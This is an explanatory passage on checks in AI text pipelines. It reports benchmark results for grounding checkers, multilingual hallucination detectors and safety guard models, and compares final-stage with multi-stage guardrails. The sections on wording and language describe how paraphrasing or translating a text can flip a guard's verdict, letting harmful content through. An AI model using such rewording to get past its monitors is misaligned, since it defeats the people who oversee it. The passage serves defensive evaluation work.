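A check that catches 90% of bad texts and blocks only 3% of good ones would be far better than current grounding checkers. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested one such checker, which their company sells, on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of 29,320 claims that people have checked against source documents. The checker breaks each claim into parts, asks up to three models about the parts, and counts a contradiction only if two models find it.

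The benchmark measures *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Guessing scores 50%. GauntletScore reached 79.5% in November 2026, level with the best single model on the public ranking. The table shows both rates, in percent, for the benchmark's summaries and for all 11 of its datasets. "Single model" means one of GauntletScore's models answering one question about the whole claim.

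| Text to check | Supported, accepted: GauntletScore | Supported, accepted: single model | Unsupported, caught: GauntletScore | Unsupported, caught: single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summary of several sentences | 95.0 | 97.4 | 57.9 | 36.8 |
| News summary of one sentence | 64.9 | 76.5 | 85.0 | 75.1 |
| Summary of an interview | 91.3 | 97.7 | 58.1 | 47.1 |
| Summary of a meeting | 88.1 | 97.3 | 72.7 | 64.7 |
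| Average of all 11 datasets | 81.9 | 89.1 | 77.2 | 66.6 |

The first row is the most worrying for a pipeline that shortens text. A summary of several sentences is often right except for one detail, such as a wrong quantity or two sides exchanged, and a model that judges it as a whole tends to pass it. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 faulty summaries and the single model 21. Much of the gain came from reading one sentence at a time. (With only 57 faulty summaries, both rates are uncertain.)

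GauntletScore was also less accurate on longer sources, with a balanced accuracy of 81.0% for sources under 200 words and 77.4% for those of 800 words or more. Simple programs can also be inaccurate. GauntletScore's rule for comparing numbers caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones.

With GauntletScore's average rates, a single final check in the example would deliver about 157 bad texts instead of 69 and block about 1,685 good ones instead of 279. The single model would deliver about 230 bad texts and block about 1,015 good ones. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmark's items are single claims, while a delivered answer usually contains several. The benchmark's answers are also public, so they may be in the models' training data.

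LLM-AggreFact does not test translated text. Studies of other languages suggest that detection accuracy falls, but by very different amounts. The detector in *MultiHaluDet* (2026), which reads a language model's internal states, scored about 98% in English, 96% in French and 76% to 79% in Amharic, a language of Ethiopia with little training data, on one benchmark. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) found that models' answers to factual questions were much less accurate in languages such as Bengali and Urdu, but detectors' ability to find the wrong answers often fell far less.

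Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, trained grounding classifiers for 30 European languages, so a team may not have to build its own. The classifiers flagged more content as unsupported in lower-resource languages, especially Icelandic. But more false alarms in Icelandic would produce the same pattern, so the finding depends on each classifier's accuracy.

None of these tests matches the medicine service's task of comparing a Spanish table with an English trial report. The closest is the test by Thellmann and colleagues, in which the best system found fewer than half of the marked translation errors. A team can test its own check by taking correct Spanish answers, introducing errors such as a missing age limit or a misplaced negation, and counting how many the check catches.

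### Verdicts that change with the wording

A safety check should give the same verdict on two texts with the same meaning. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested this with six open guard models. Each guard gives a text a score from 0 to 1 and classifies it as safe if the score is at least 0.5. One guard scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, so it classified the second refusal as unsafe.

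A small language model wrote several paraphrases of each original text and removed those it judged to have a different meaning. The table shows the percentage of originals for which at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict, grouped by the original's score.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Uncertain (between) | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
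| LLaMA Guard 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |

Among confident verdicts, then, only passes were quite stable. The instability of rejections matters most for retries, because if a guard rejects an answer and the pipeline has a model reword it, the new version may pass with its harmful content intact. Regenerating the answer from the sources is safer than rewording it.

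The rates would be lower for a single paraphrase, since the table counts an original if any of its paraphrases changed the verdict. Some paraphrases also changed the meaning. For example, "Prevent any unauthorized access" scored 0.90 and "Don't let anyone in" scored 0.21, but only the first allows authorized people in.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to be more consistent. They computed one target score for each set of paraphrases and adjusted the guard until every paraphrase scored close to it. Using the average as the target made the guards drift towards calling everything safe, which is consistent but useless. Pinneri and Louizos therefore chose a more cautious target when a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest, using a score near the unsafe end of the set.

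Averaged over the three groups, reversal rates fell from 28–51% to 7–25%. Accuracy on a separate safety benchmark rose slightly for five guards and barely changed for the sixth. The improvement carried over only partly to styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk. In those styles, reversals of confident rejections fell for all six guards, but reversals of confident passes rose for three.

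### Verdicts that change with the language

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe. In 1,220 test cases, they translated the user's request and changed nothing else. They also ran a placebo, altering only the spaces in the request, to measure how often a verdict changes for no good reason. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed for six of the guards.

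| Guard | Placebo | French | Turkish | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.8 | Not tested |
| GLM 5.2 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.5 | Not tested |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 4.5 | 5.7 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 3.8 | 3.5 | 7.9 | 11.1 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | 1.6 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 11.9 |

Adding extra spaces as a placebo changed nearly as many of GLM 5.2's verdicts as Turkish did, so without the placebo, the model would have seemed more sensitive to Turkish than it was. For another guard, gpt-oss-120b, the placebo alone changed 12.7% of verdicts. Any team that compares verdicts before and after a stage needs a control like this.

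Language affected most of the smaller guards. Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters mainly blocked more safe actions, by up to 5 percentage points. Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters became significantly worse at catching unsafe actions, by up to 7.4 points. The four guards trained specifically for agents changed their verdicts most.

The stability of the leading models is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemini gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the request, so its result does not show that it understands requests in Amharic. The translated request was also only background to the action being judged, whereas in a pipeline the guard has to judge the translated text itself.

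*'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) tests that situation with hate speech in Urdu. Five models labelled each text in Urdu and in English translation, and the two labels differed for between 15.9% and 31.6% of the texts. In 2.4% to 9.9% of cases, the models missed harmful content in Urdu that they had flagged in English. Some of the differences may come from the translations, but a service that delivers Urdu has reason to run its safety check on an English version as well. It still needs to check the Urdu text, since that is what readers receive.

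### One check at the end or one at every stage

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, placed a guard at each of four stages in a system that plans a research task, searches the web and writes a report. They added the guards one at a time and ran the system on 828 requests, some harmful and some not. The first column of figures shows how often the system successfully defended against harmful content, and the second shows how often it refused acceptable requests.

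| Guards in use | Successful defence (%) | Needless refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 13.7 |
| Request | 45.1 | 6.4 |
| Request and plan | 48.4 | 6.5 |
| Request, plan and web sources | 50.1 | 6.8 |
| All four, including the final report | 53.7 | 6.5 |

The first guard accounts for more than half of the improvement, but this doesn't mean early checks are better than late ones. The final guard could catch only what the other three had missed, and the experiment had no run with the final guard alone. In many test cases, the harm was already in the request. In the medicine service, however, the request and draft were fine, and the later stages caused the damage.

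The final guard was also too weak to rely on by itself. Depending on the model, it missed between 41% and 61% of the reports it should have flagged. When it found a less serious problem, it rewrote the report. The procedure then scored the new version for qualities such as coherence and safety instead of repeating the classification.

Early checks can save time and money by preventing wasted work. On a set of harmful requests, Zhou and colleagues' system took 0.3 seconds on average with its first check and 4.0 seconds without it, because the check stopped most requests before they reached the language model. Early checks save much less on ordinary traffic. In the example of 10,000 drafts, an early check stops 735 texts before the later stages but adds 9,265 checks. It saves money only if summarizing, translating and formatting a text cost more than about 12.6 times as much as checking it.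 The service can avoid most of the delay by starting the summary while the draft check is still running and discarding the summary if the draft fails.

Some faults are easier to find early, and some can't be found at the end. A final grounding check will pass a faithful summary of a retracted trial unless something else has tested the source. A privacy check has to run before personal details leave the hospital, since blocking the finished letter can't undo the disclosure. These early checks must also be able to stop the pipeline. When Zhou and colleagues let their first check record its rejections without enforcing them, the share of harmful requests stopped fell from 81.5% to 54.0%, even though the later safety checks were still running.

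Checking every stage also shows where the damage occurred. Zhou and colleagues' system records which stage made each decision, the rule and evidence it used, and the outcome, even for texts that pass. A final check on the medicine service's table would show only that the cell is unsupported, and the team might spend a week improving the translator when the summarizer was also at fault.

The service can get most of this information with fewer checks by storing the text that leaves each stage and checking those earlier versions only when the final check fails. If the draft passes and the summary fails, the summarizer is the likely cause. A single result may be wrong, but a pattern over many failures will show which stage needs work. For the 900 texts blocked in the example, checking the draft, the summary and the translation takes 2,700 additional checks, compared with 30,000 for checking all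 three versions of every text. This method can't explain the 69 bad texts that the final check passed. To find those, people have to read a random sample of the delivered answers and compare them with the sources.
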